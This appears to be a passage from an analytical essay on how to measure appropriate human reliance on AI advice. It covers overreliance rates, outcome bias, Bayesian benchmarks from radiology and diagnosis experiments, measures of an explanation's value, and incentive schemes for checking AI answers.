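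Schemmer and colleagues concede that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always rely on whichever party does better on average. They say their measure is for tasks in which a good share of the errors are systematic, so that a person might learn to spot them. This restriction is reasonable, but researchers who use the measure then have to show that their task meets it, and the labels provide no evidence of that.

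Their formal definition of appropriate reliance has a related difficulty. It requires the person with the AI to do better than either would alone, and sets no target for either rate. In the 100 cases, nobody can beat the AI's 90, so even the best possible behaviour does not meet the definition.

### Reporting both rates, or averaging over many cases

One natural repair is to report overreliance and underreliance together. This exposes the colleague who ignores the AI, because her RAIR is 0%. But her pair of rates is the mirror image of the pair for someone who always follows the AI, and both pairs average 50%. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer in a random share $q$ of their disagreements. Then

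$$\text{RAIR} = q, \qquad \text{RSR} = 1 - q, \qquad \text{cases right} = 60 + 30q$$

The two rates add up to 100% whatever $q$ is, which correctly indicates that she cannot tell good advice from bad. But the rates alone don't show which value of $q$ is best. Her score improves the more often she follows the AI, because switching would help in 36 cases and hurt in only six. Guo and colleagues account for these missing counts by measuring reliance loss and discrimination loss in points.

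If people agree more often with an AI's right answers and less often with its wrong ones, their reliance has improved however often the AI is right, and no benchmark is needed to show it. For example, when Kim and colleagues added links to sources below Theta's answers that had no explanation, agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4% and agreement with wrong ones fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. Explanations without sources increased both kinds of agreement, so whether they help depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious the errors are.

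Comparing the two rates can also help avoid misreading either one. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, and half of the participants saw the AI's advice with the influential words highlighted. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR slipped from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within chance. An RSR of 71.9% means that participants without highlighting gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time. They switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, so their high RSR mostly reflects a reluctance to switch at all, although the researchers took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, the corresponding figures were 30.6% and 38.9%, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong,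 though the statistical evidence for the improvement is borderline.

This experiment also shows that the rates can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. The AI was generally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and they gave participants no accuracy figure. They had a practical reason, since the AI would have made only about two errors on 16 randomly chosen reviews. But the selection changes which strategy is best. Participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, so in ordinary use, someone who could not spot the AI's errors would do better to accept all its advice. In the test, accepting all its advice would have scored 50%, which is worse than ignoring the AI.

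Collecting more cases doesn't average out the luck if the researcher still calculates the rates separately for right and wrong advice, because the overreliance rate then includes only cases in which the AI was wrong. In 10,000 cases like the 100 above, a person who always follows the AI accepts all 1,000 of its errors, so her overreliance rate is still 100%.

Averaging the simple labels over every case ranks the two people correctly, with appropriate reliance in 90% of cases for the person who always follows the AI and 60% for the colleague who never does. But in a yes-or-no task, these labels count a decision as appropriate exactly when the final answer is right, so the average equals accuracy. Accuracy is worth reporting, but it can rise without people getting any better at spotting the AI's mistakes, as it did in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

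Fok and Weld give an example of two people whose reliance is labelled almost perfect but whose accuracy differs widely. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right, so they follow its right advice and reject the rest. Avery is right 80% of the time on her own and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. This seems a weaker objection than the others, because a measure of reliance does not have to reflect people's skill without the AI. But it does show why good reliance scores are a poor substitute for measuring the team's performance.

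### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results outside AI research too. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every pair, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

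In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. This study used a single scenario, but *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports the same bias in all four of its dilemmas, though the size of the effect varied.

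Very few participants in the replication (44) said they should ignore the outcome, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most people were therefore applying a standard they accepted, but that does not make it a good standard. They all knew the 8% risk before they rated the decision, and they learned nothing more from the man's death about what the physician could have known.

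Outcomes can be fair evidence in other circumstances. Baron and Hershey point out that after a disaster, a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably suspect that there were warning signs. People also learn from outcomes the probabilities they need for similar decisions later. If one doctor accepts far more wrong AI advice than colleagues with similar patients, her hospital has good reason to look into how she uses the system. Outcomes are weaker evidence in a laboratory study, where the researcher chose everything on the screen and already knows how accurate the AI is.

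None of these experiments tested researchers who label reliance, and someone who applies a stated definition consistently is not making the students' mistake. Readers of the results are more likely to go wrong, because "overreliance" sounds like a criticism. A reader who learns that people overrelied on 80% of wrong answers may well conclude that those people were careless.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explicitly propose an outcome-based definition for language models, under which a person overrelies if she relies on the model and does not achieve the outcome she wanted. They have good reason to look beyond the model's answer, because requests for career or relationship advice often have no correct answer to grade against. They also suggest waiting days or weeks before measuring some outcomes, which leaves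 more time for luck to affect them. Someone who takes sound advice to accept a job, and loses it when the firm unexpectedly fails, would count as having overrelied under this definition.

When the same paper counts reported AI incidents, it defines overreliance differently, as relying on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. A person can check carefully and still accept a wrong output, or accept a correct one without checking, so the two definitions will often classify the same case differently. The second definition concerns how the person decided, so it is closer to an assessment of her strategy.

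### What it takes to judge the strategy

Fok and Weld instead recommend strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The idea is older than the current research on AI advice, as Schemmer and colleagues cite work from 2008 that called it appropriate always to rely on automation that is right 99% of the time when the human is right 50% of the time. By this standard, following the AI is appropriate in all 100 cases above, including the ten in which it is wrong. The colleague who ignores it underrelies in all 42 disagreements, including the six in which she is right.

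To apply this standard, a researcher needs to estimate how accurate both the AI and the person are on relevant cases. She also needs to know what information the person had, and studies seldom record much of this. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their summary table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine scepticism. A participant who looked for a second source and found nothing useful can get the same reliance score as one who never thought of looking.

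The standard also leaves a harder problem open, which is what information the expectation should use. Fok and Weld list several possibilities:

- Past performance alone. The person follows whichever party has the better record, which can never produce complementary performance.
- Past performance and the features of the case. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, because they know that it often fails there.
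- Past performance and the AI's recommendation. If an AI rarely raises a false alarm, a person can accept its alarms and examine only the cases it clears.
- Past performance and the AI's explanation, which they think rarely adds much.

The choice can change whether a decision counts as appropriate reliance or overreliance. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are scans from an old machine that the person knows well and the AI's developers hardly used in training. On these, the AI is right 12 times and the person 15 times. On the other 80, the AI is right 78 times and the person 45 times, so their totals are still 90 and 60. Based on the totals, she should always follow the AI, but based on the record for each machine, she should trust herself on scans from the old one, and she would then get 93 cases right. If she accepts the AI's answer on a scan from the old machine, she relies appropriately by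 the totals but overrelies by the record for that machine.

It is also unclear whether expected performance should be based on the person's own estimates of accuracy or on the true accuracies. Fok and Weld warn that team performance may drop if people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI. This suggests that a person could follow the recommended strategy using a bad estimate. A researcher who used the true accuracies would call the same behaviour a mistake, even if the person had no way to learn those accuracies.

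Mishra and colleagues chose their car listings so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdict based on the photographs agreed with the one based on the technical details. Seeing the two verdicts agree still made participants more likely to follow the advice. The researchers note that machine-learning work commonly treats conflict between such verdicts as a sign of a less reliable prediction. A participant who assumed the same would have been wrong about these listings, but the assumption would have been reasonable.

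As an analyst adds information, strategy grading also moves closer to outcome grading. If the expectation accounts for every fact that determines the answer, the AI's chance of being right becomes either 0 or 100%, and the two standards agree. This is why an outcome label suited the question about Brazil, where the decisive figures were on the screen. For the identical loan applications, no information available at the time could have made the standards agree. Most tasks fall between these two cases, and Fok and Weld do not say how much of the available information a person should have used. They suggest that researchers who do not adopt the strategy-graded definition give up the term "appropriate reliance", and they consider the joint performance of the person and the AI a better goal in any case.

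## Does it matter that people are not Bayesian?

The ideal agent uses everything she has been told about a case and combines it by Bayes's rule. People often do neither, and some critics think this refutes the rational-agent standard. The strength of this objection depends partly on how people depart from the ideal. Two recent experiments measured these departures in some detail.

### Radiologists and an AI that read the same X-ray

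In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that past patients had certain chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the round, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray. Doctors can seldom be certain whether a patient had such a condition, so the researchers scored each estimate against the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

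The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its output moved their estimates about 18% closer to it. But their accuracy did not improve on average. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when the AI was uncertain. Seeing patients' clinical histories reduced their average error by 4%.

An ideal agent could not produce this pattern, because extra information never lowers her expected score. The radiologists therefore did not reason by Bayes's rule, did not know how the AI's output relates to disease, or both.

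To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal's team fitted a model to 11,420 pairs of estimates, in which the same radiologist had judged the same patient with and without the AI. The model works in log-odds, where Bayes's rule becomes simple addition:

$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times \text{evidence from the AI} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is when the patient has the condition than when the patient does not. An ideal agent has $b = d = 1$, and she works out the AI's evidence given what she has already seen. In the best-fitting version, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

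Ignoring the overlap can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the condition because it is three times the usual rate. With the fitted weights, she would raise her estimate to about 67%. But if her readings and the AI's usually agree, she has a reason to lower her estimate, because the AI processed the same shadow and arrived at only 30%. In the experiment, when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where the ideal agent would have lowered them.

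Underweighting alone could not have made the radiologists worse, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. In the fitted model, the harm comes from radiologists treating the two readings as independent, the same mistake Amin and colleagues studied in theory.

### Diagnosing dengue in Europe

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested whether an AI with lopsided errors makes people neglect base rates. Its 46 British participants, most with little medical knowledge, diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms that all three diseases can cause. They had read that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. They diagnosed each patient, saw the AI's advice and could then change their diagnosis. One AI was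 trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, the other mostly on dengue cases. Each participant judged 60 patients with each AI, and both AIs were wrong about half of them.

According to the study's regression, participants gave about 63 dengue answers for every 100 cold answers before seeing the balanced AI's advice, and about 50 after. With the unbalanced AI, the figure rose from about 70 to 110. Participants using the unbalanced AI also gave more dengue answers as the session went on, even before seeing its advice on a new patient.

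The researchers conclude that participants showed little neglect of dengue's rarity at first, since they chose it less often than a cold, and that the unbalanced AI then created or worsened the bias. The first conclusion seems generous, because participants answered "dengue" 63 times for every 100 colds, while an ideal agent who believed the instructions would almost never have given that answer for such nonspecific symptoms. But the patients on the screen did not follow European prevalence. In the balanced condition the three diseases were about equally common, and an agent who knew that would have answered "dengue" more than 63 times for every 100 colds.

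The drift towards dengue has an innocent interpretation as well. A participant who saw the AI diagnose dengue again and again might have inferred that dengue was common among these patients, and a Bayesian who trusted the AI would have done the same. (The researchers suggest anchoring, or sticking too closely to an earlier figure or answer, as another possible explanation for some of the results.)

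So neither experiment establishes that people break Bayes's rule itself. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their radiologists updated badly or updated correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI. The difference affects how to help them, because people with mistaken beliefs need better information about the AI, while people who update badly need training or a system that does the arithmetic. In both cases, people fall short of the ideal agent, who has accurate beliefs about the AI and updates correctly.

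### The normative reply

Jessica Hullman replied to this kind of objection in October 2025. She accepts that people violate the axioms of decision theory and lack complete information, well-defined preferences and unlimited mental capacity. But she sees these as descriptive objections to a normative theory, which she understands as a logic of consistent choice under uncertainty.

She also has a practical reason for starting from an agent without limits. Researchers can calculate the ideal agent's score, but they rarely know how incomplete a real person's information is or how limited that person's capacity is, so they cannot be confident in a realistic model.

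The radiology experiment supports this reply. The AI made no difference on average, but a comparison with an optimal combination of the radiologists' information and the AI's suggests that it could have helped, which a hospital might miss if it saw only the average. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking of patients scores 1, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the combination 0.88. The radiologists knew things that the AI did not, and the loss came from how they combined their own information with the AI's.

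The objection is stronger against using the ideal agent to predict what people will do with a new tool. A hospital that planned for ideal radiologists, for example, would choose the wrong system. An ideal radiologist should always see the AI's output, because it can only help her. Agarwal's team calculated who should read which X-rays for one condition, given the cost of radiologists' time and of missed diagnoses. If radiologists were ideal and a missed case cost $10,000, the best policy would give 79% of cases to a radiologist with the AI. Given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best policy never involved them in more than about half the cases, however much a missed diagnosis cost, and they read most of those without the AI.

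Hullman's reply doesn't conflict with this, since she never claims that the ideal agent predicts behaviour. But the benchmark can only show how much there is to gain, and finding out which arrangement achieves that gain requires data on real people.

### Whether falling short is a fault

Engineers compare engines with the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows. No engine reaches it, but the comparison shows how much energy a better design might save. Comparing radiologists with an ideal agent can be useful in the same way, but words such as "bias" and "overreliance" make it easy to blame the radiologists for falling short.

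To match the ideal agent in the radiology experiment, a radiologist would have to know how her own estimates, the AI's probabilities and the true condition vary together. The researchers estimated this relationship with a machine-learning method and thousands of past readings. The radiologists had read a summary of the AI's performance and seen its output for 50 sample patients, but they could hardly have learned from these how far its errors overlapped with their own. It would be unfair to call a radiologist careless for not making an adjustment that the researchers needed so much data to work out.

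Participants in other experiments often get even less information. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 papers on people working with AI. In the typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in a single session, without practice, and were never told whether an answer was right. Only ten of the papers included any condition with such feedback. People who never learn when the AI is wrong have little chance of working out when to overrule it.

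It is fairer to judge people against a policy they could have followed. Most of the radiologists would have scored higher by copying the AI's figures, which takes no calculation. But to see that this was the better policy, a radiologist would have to know that she was less accurate than the AI, and many people misjudge their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

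This part of the objection holds. The distance from the benchmark measures a loss, but whether the loss is anyone's fault depends on what the person could have known and done, and how much effort that would have taken. Hullman and her co-authors already accept part of this. They insist that researchers should not say participants decided badly unless the participants had enough information to find the best answer.

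### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Human limits matter in another way when the thing being judged is an explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an ideal agent who already has the features of a case and the AI's output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Write $X$ for the features, $\hat{Y}$ for the AI's output, $Z$ for the explanation and $R$ for the ideal agent's expected payoff with the information in the subscript. Then

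$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing anything more about the true state, then A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem. A doctor who has a scan, the AI's flag and a heat map of the scan can ignore the heat map, so her information is at least as useful as that of a doctor who has only the scan and the flag. But if the second doctor is ideal and knows how the software works, she can produce the heat map herself, so her information is at least as useful as the first doctor's. The two doctors' information is therefore equally useful.

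The same reasoning makes the AI's prediction redundant, because an ideal doctor with all the data that the AI used would already know what those data imply about the disease. The theorem is therefore a poor argument against explanations in particular, since it would equally show that nobody needs the AI.

The theorem does not apply if the software draws on test results that the doctor cannot see, because a heat map or written rationale might then reveal something about those results. It also assumes an agent who can extract all the information in a scan, which no doctor can do.

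Jessica Hullman suggests in her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that results like this may be why some researchers think such explanations can't be useful. She and her co-authors conclude instead that anyone who expects such an explanation to improve people's decisions is assuming that people don't already use the case information as an ideal agent would, because these explanations couldn't improve the decisions of people who were fully Bayesian.

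Explanations might help people because people have limits, so pointing out those limits does not discredit a framework that takes them into account. But the objection is stronger against a framework that relies on the ideal agent alone. She cannot tell a good heat map from a bad one, since neither adds anything to the information she already has.

### Three measures of an explanation's value

Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore use the ideal agent to find out how much there is to gain and real people to find out how much an explanation delivers. Their three measures are:

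| Measure | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | The most anyone could gain from the case information, compared with knowing only the prior |
| Human-complementary value | $R_X - R_{A^H}$ | The part of that information which people's decisions without the explanation do not already contain |
| Behavioural value | $B - B_{\neg E}$ | The change in people's actual payoff when they receive the explanation |

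Here $R_\varnothing$ is the rational baseline, $A^H$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and $B$ and $B_{\neg E}$ are people's average payoffs with and without the explanation.

Suppose half of a set of reviews are fake. An ideal agent who knows only this classifies 50% correctly, and one who can also read the reviews classifies 80% correctly. People without an explanation get 60%, and an ideal agent who knew only their answers could do no better. If an explanation raises people's score to 65%, its theoretic value is 30 points (80 − 50), its human-complementary value is 20 (80 − 60) and its behavioural value is 5 (65 − 60). With the explanation, people achieve a quarter of the improvement that was still possible.

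The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of the same task. Guo and her co-authors see this as an advantage, because researchers should choose a task with room for improvement before they compare designs. They also rank explanations by what an ideal agent could learn from each one alone, but warn that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice, since most of an explanation's benefit may come from helping people use the case itself.

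A low human-complementary value does not always mean that people have nothing to gain from an explanation. The value depends on the information in people's decisions, which people can themselves use badly. In an extreme case, a doctor who answered every yes-or-no question wrongly would have a human-complementary value of zero, because an ideal agent could reverse all her answers and be right every time. A good explanation might still help her enormously.

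The behavioural value can even exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the prior. Guo and her co-authors take this as a sign of a badly designed task, because just telling people the prior might have helped.

### What kind of limit an explanation could help with

An explanation that is useless to an ideal agent could help people for several reasons. The same paper sketches three agents with different limits:

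- A misinformed agent gets only a blurred version of the case information, like a tired radiologist who misses details of a scan. An explanation helps her if its connection with the truth is easier to use than that of the raw scan.
- A misoptimizing agent has the right beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action, because of haste or limited computing power. An explanation helps her estimate whether the AI is right, and she can then lean on its answer in proportion to that estimate.
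- An uninformed agent has no idea how the case features or the AI's answers relate to the truth. She has no grounds for judging the AI's answer or its explanation, so an explanation can help her only if it contains the relevant information outright, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

The misoptimizing agent shows how an explanation might be useful without proving the AI's answer correct. If the AI's mistakes tend to come with heat maps that highlight irrelevant parts of the scan, a radiologist who knows what is relevant can treat such a heat map as a warning. The paper makes a similar point against Fok and Weld, who argue that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the AI's recommendation.

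These sketches show that limited agents can benefit, but the researchers did not fit them to anyone's behaviour. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues don't match any of the three neatly. They had useful knowledge and changed their assessments in response to the AI, but they misjudged how much of its evidence was new. A heat map might help by showing a radiologist that the AI's output depended on a shadow she had already noticed. But it might also make the AI more persuasive and the double counting worse. The experiment can't settle this, because the AI gave the radiologists only probabilities.

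### Random heat maps that raised accuracy

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their measures to the hotel-review experiment that Lai and Tan (2019) reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. One group in that experiment saw a fake heat map, which highlighted words at random. The gains in accuracy over the AI's answer alone were:

| Display added to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
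|---|---|---|
| Real heat map | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heat map | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random heat map carried no information about why the AI gave its answer, but it produced 70% of the real heat map's gain. The intervals overlap, so these figures do not establish whether the real heat map was better or the two were equal. Comparing the two groups directly would be a sharper test than checking for overlap.

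The random heat map most likely helped because it made people accept the AI's answer more often. Participants would have done better if they had accepted every answer, so almost anything that made the AI more convincing would have helped them. The highlighting might also have made them read more carefully. In both cases, the improvement did not come from the content of the explanation.

The same display would lower people's accuracy if the AI were usually wrong when they disagreed with it. This is a problem for judging explanations by accuracy alone. If the aim is only to improve decisions on these reviews with this AI, a random heat map that works is a success, and its behavioural value correctly reflects that. But researchers usually want to know whether an explanation helped people understand or assess the AI's answer, and a rise in accuracy does not show that. Using a fake explanation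 as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, would help separate the effect of the content from the effect of having something on the screen.

The measures did better on another experiment, in which participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. With one exception, the explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions lacked, and Guo and her co-authors say their framework would have predicted the poor result. The fit is encouraging, though they made the calculation after the results were known.

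### What the large meta-analysis counted

For the broader claim that explanations seldom improve decisions, the same paper cites a meta-analysis that it wrongly describes as covering "370 studies". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size is the result of one comparison, so an experiment with several displays or performance measures contributes several. These often share participants, so 370 effect sizes contain much less independent evidence than 370 studies would. Vaccaro and her co-authors allowed for this in their statistics. About a tenth of the effect sizes come from tasks such as writing text or making images rather than making decisions.

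Roughly half of the effect sizes came from experiments that included an explanation. Providing explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The analysis mostly compares experiments that had explanations with others that did not, and these differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Results varied greatly, so the average could be near zero even if explanations helped in some settings and did harm in others. All the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most current AI systems existed.

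Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same papers and found that the average hid a difference between studies with and without feedback on the right answers. They measured how far the pair outperformed the better of the two partners, in standard deviations. Where people received explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 (148 effect sizes). Where they received both, it did better by 0.30, although this estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain the difference. But the pattern is what one would expect from the sketch of the uninformed agent, since feedback is one of the few ways people can learn when to believe an AI's answers and explanations.

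## When checking the AI costs effort

People may know how to judge an AI's answer and still not do it, because it takes time. A doctor who reads scans better than the AI might accept its reading to get to the next patient. An ideal rational agent never faces this choice, so some critics would instead judge people by what is sensible with limited time and attention.

### Standards for people with limited time

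Herbert Simon's alternative to the ideal agent was a person who satisfices, which means she stops looking once she finds an option that is good enough. A doctor who satisfices might accept the AI's reading because it fits the patient's symptoms, without asking whether another half hour of checking would improve on it.

Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out, brings back the idea of a best choice but applies it to ways of thinking. Each strategy $h$, such as "accept the AI's answer" or "read the scan yourself", has an expected payoff and a cost in time and effort. The sensible strategy has the best balance of the two:

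$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big\{E[\text{payoff} \mid h] - \text{cost}(h)\big\}$$

By this standard, a careful reading is a mistake if it costs more than the errors it prevents.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that quick thinking need not sacrifice accuracy. In one of his examples, someone guessing which of two cities is larger uses only the most reliable clue that separates them, such as which one is a capital. Rules like this sometimes predict new cases better than equations that weigh every clue, because an equation with many weights also fits accidental patterns in the data used to build it. A hospital could similarly tell its doctors to read a scan themselves if the AI's confidence is below 70% and otherwise accept its answer. Gigerenzer would judge this rule by how well it works in that hospital, whether or not it resembles Bayes's rule.

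The ideal agent's score is still an upper bound because she already knows the true probabilities. Real doctors always have to estimate them from limited data, and simple rules can beat methods that depend on such estimates.

### When it pays to follow a less accurate AI

The model by Holstein and colleagues has the same form as resource-rational analysis, with only two strategies. A person can accept the AI's answer for free or work the case out herself at an effort cost $\lambda$. A right answer earns $\gamma$ and a wrong one loses $\beta$. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person with probability $P_H$, accepting is at least as good when

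$$P_{AI}\,\gamma - (1-P_{AI})\,\beta \;\ge\; P_H\,\gamma - (1-P_H)\,\beta - \lambda$$

Adding $\beta$ to both sides and dividing by $\gamma + \beta$ gives

$$P_{AI} \;\ge\; P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

The last term is the amount of accuracy worth giving up to save the effort. Suppose the person is right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, the reward and the penalty are both 1, and the effort costs 0.2. The last term is then 0.2/2, or 10 percentage points, so she should accept answers from any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. Accepting this AI's answers earns her 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while doing the work herself earns 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.5.

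Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had already derived this condition, with the reward fixed at 1, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). Because they count the person's effort as a loss to the team, they conclude that she is right to accept the AI's answer under this condition and that developers should train the AI to suit her. Holstein and colleagues call the same choice overreliance.

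### Sensible for the doctor, worse for the patient

Now suppose the decision is medical, and the patient considers a wrong answer ten times as bad as a right one is good. With a penalty of 10, accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and reading the scan herself is worth 0.85 − 1.5 − 0.2 = −0.85 to the doctor. The accuracy worth giving up to avoid that effort falls to 0.2/11, which is less than two percentage points. The AI is five points less accurate than the doctor, so she should read the scan herself. With these figures, reading the scan is the better choice once the penalty exceeds 3.

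The doctor's skill, the AI's accuracy and the effort are the same in both calculations. If her own loss from an error is only 1, accepting the AI's answer is reasonable for her, but the patient gets a worse decision than he would have if she had done a little more work. Calling this "overreliance" without saying whose payoffs are used makes it hard to see what should change. Training her to judge the AI better would not help, since she judged it correctly. Her hospital might help more by giving her fewer scans to read or holding her more responsible for mistakes.

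*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar conflict between a worker and the institution that employs her. The worker chooses how often to delegate a task to the AI and how carefully to check the result, and she redoes the task if she spots an error. The institution has more to lose from a failure than she does, and it bears only part of the burden of her effort.

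We can use the paper's default figures to compare two workers who differ only in how easily they spot the AI's errors. Each is right 75% of the time when working alone, the AI is right 65% of the time, and doing the task by hand costs 2.5 units of effort. If each worker does what is best for herself, the results are:

| | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
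| Either worker, without AI | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Poor checker, with AI | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Good checker, with AI | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The poor checker delegates everything and checks nothing, because checking would catch too few errors to be worth her effort. Both workers are better off with the AI, but the institution gains from one and loses from the other, although neither has misjudged anything. In this model, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, so a small difference in ability can switch a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating it all. The model shows that perfectly rational workers can harm their institution in this way, but it doesn't estimate how often they do.

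### Paying people to work the answer out

Holstein and colleagues propose to resolve the conflict with a bonus for people who work out the right answer themselves. A bonus of $\lambda/P_H$ exactly offsets the effort in expectation. In the first example, this bonus is about 0.24, and with it the person would choose whichever source was more accurate.

They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. Each participant saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or choose from 16 categories on a separate screen. The researchers selected pictures so that the AI was better on a third of them, people were better on another third, and the two were about equal on the rest. They assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes, all with the same maximum payout:

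| | Standard | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | £0.06 | £0.03 | £0.03 |
| Bonus for working it out correctly | None | £0.03 | £0.06, only if the AI's confidence was low |
| AI answers accepted without trying the task | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced acceptance but hardly changed accuracy. Compared with the standard scheme, acceptance fell by 1.59 standard deviations with the fixed bonus and 1.34 with the targeted one. Accuracy fell by 0.10 standard deviations with the fixed bonus and rose by 0.09 with the targeted one. The paper reports both accuracy differences as highly significant, but with 60 people in each group, differences this small would normally be well within the range expected by chance.

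The targeted bonus looks better on the pictures where people tend to beat the AI. Accuracy on these rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, or 0.25 standard deviations, although this too could be chance in groups of this size. But participants with the targeted bonus finished fewer pictures. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives roughly 15 right answers each, compared with 16 under the standard scheme, so an employer who cared about total output might prefer the standard scheme.

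Some participants got around the rules. Under the fixed bonus, participants chose to work out the answer themselves and then submitted the same answer as the AI in 45.4% of cases, compared with 17.3% under the standard scheme. In some of these cases they must have reached the AI's answer independently. But participants also wrote that they chose to work out the answer to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI.

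The standard scheme shows how ordinary pay can make accepting the AI's answer sensible. When designing the study, the researchers assumed that working out a picture would take 20 seconds. At that speed, a person who never accepted the AI's answer would finish 15 pictures, get half of them right and earn about 45p. A person who accepted all 30 answers would also get half right, but would earn about 90p. Participants turned out to be faster than this, but the time limit still gave them a good reason to accept.

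### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

A designer can try to reduce the effort of checking instead of paying for it. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their example, an AI answers that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

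For many problems in computer science, finding a solution can take far longer than confirming one, but this is not true of most decisions studied in research on AI advice. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced it, a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI is right. No explanation could settle whether someone will be re-arrested, since the outcome depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

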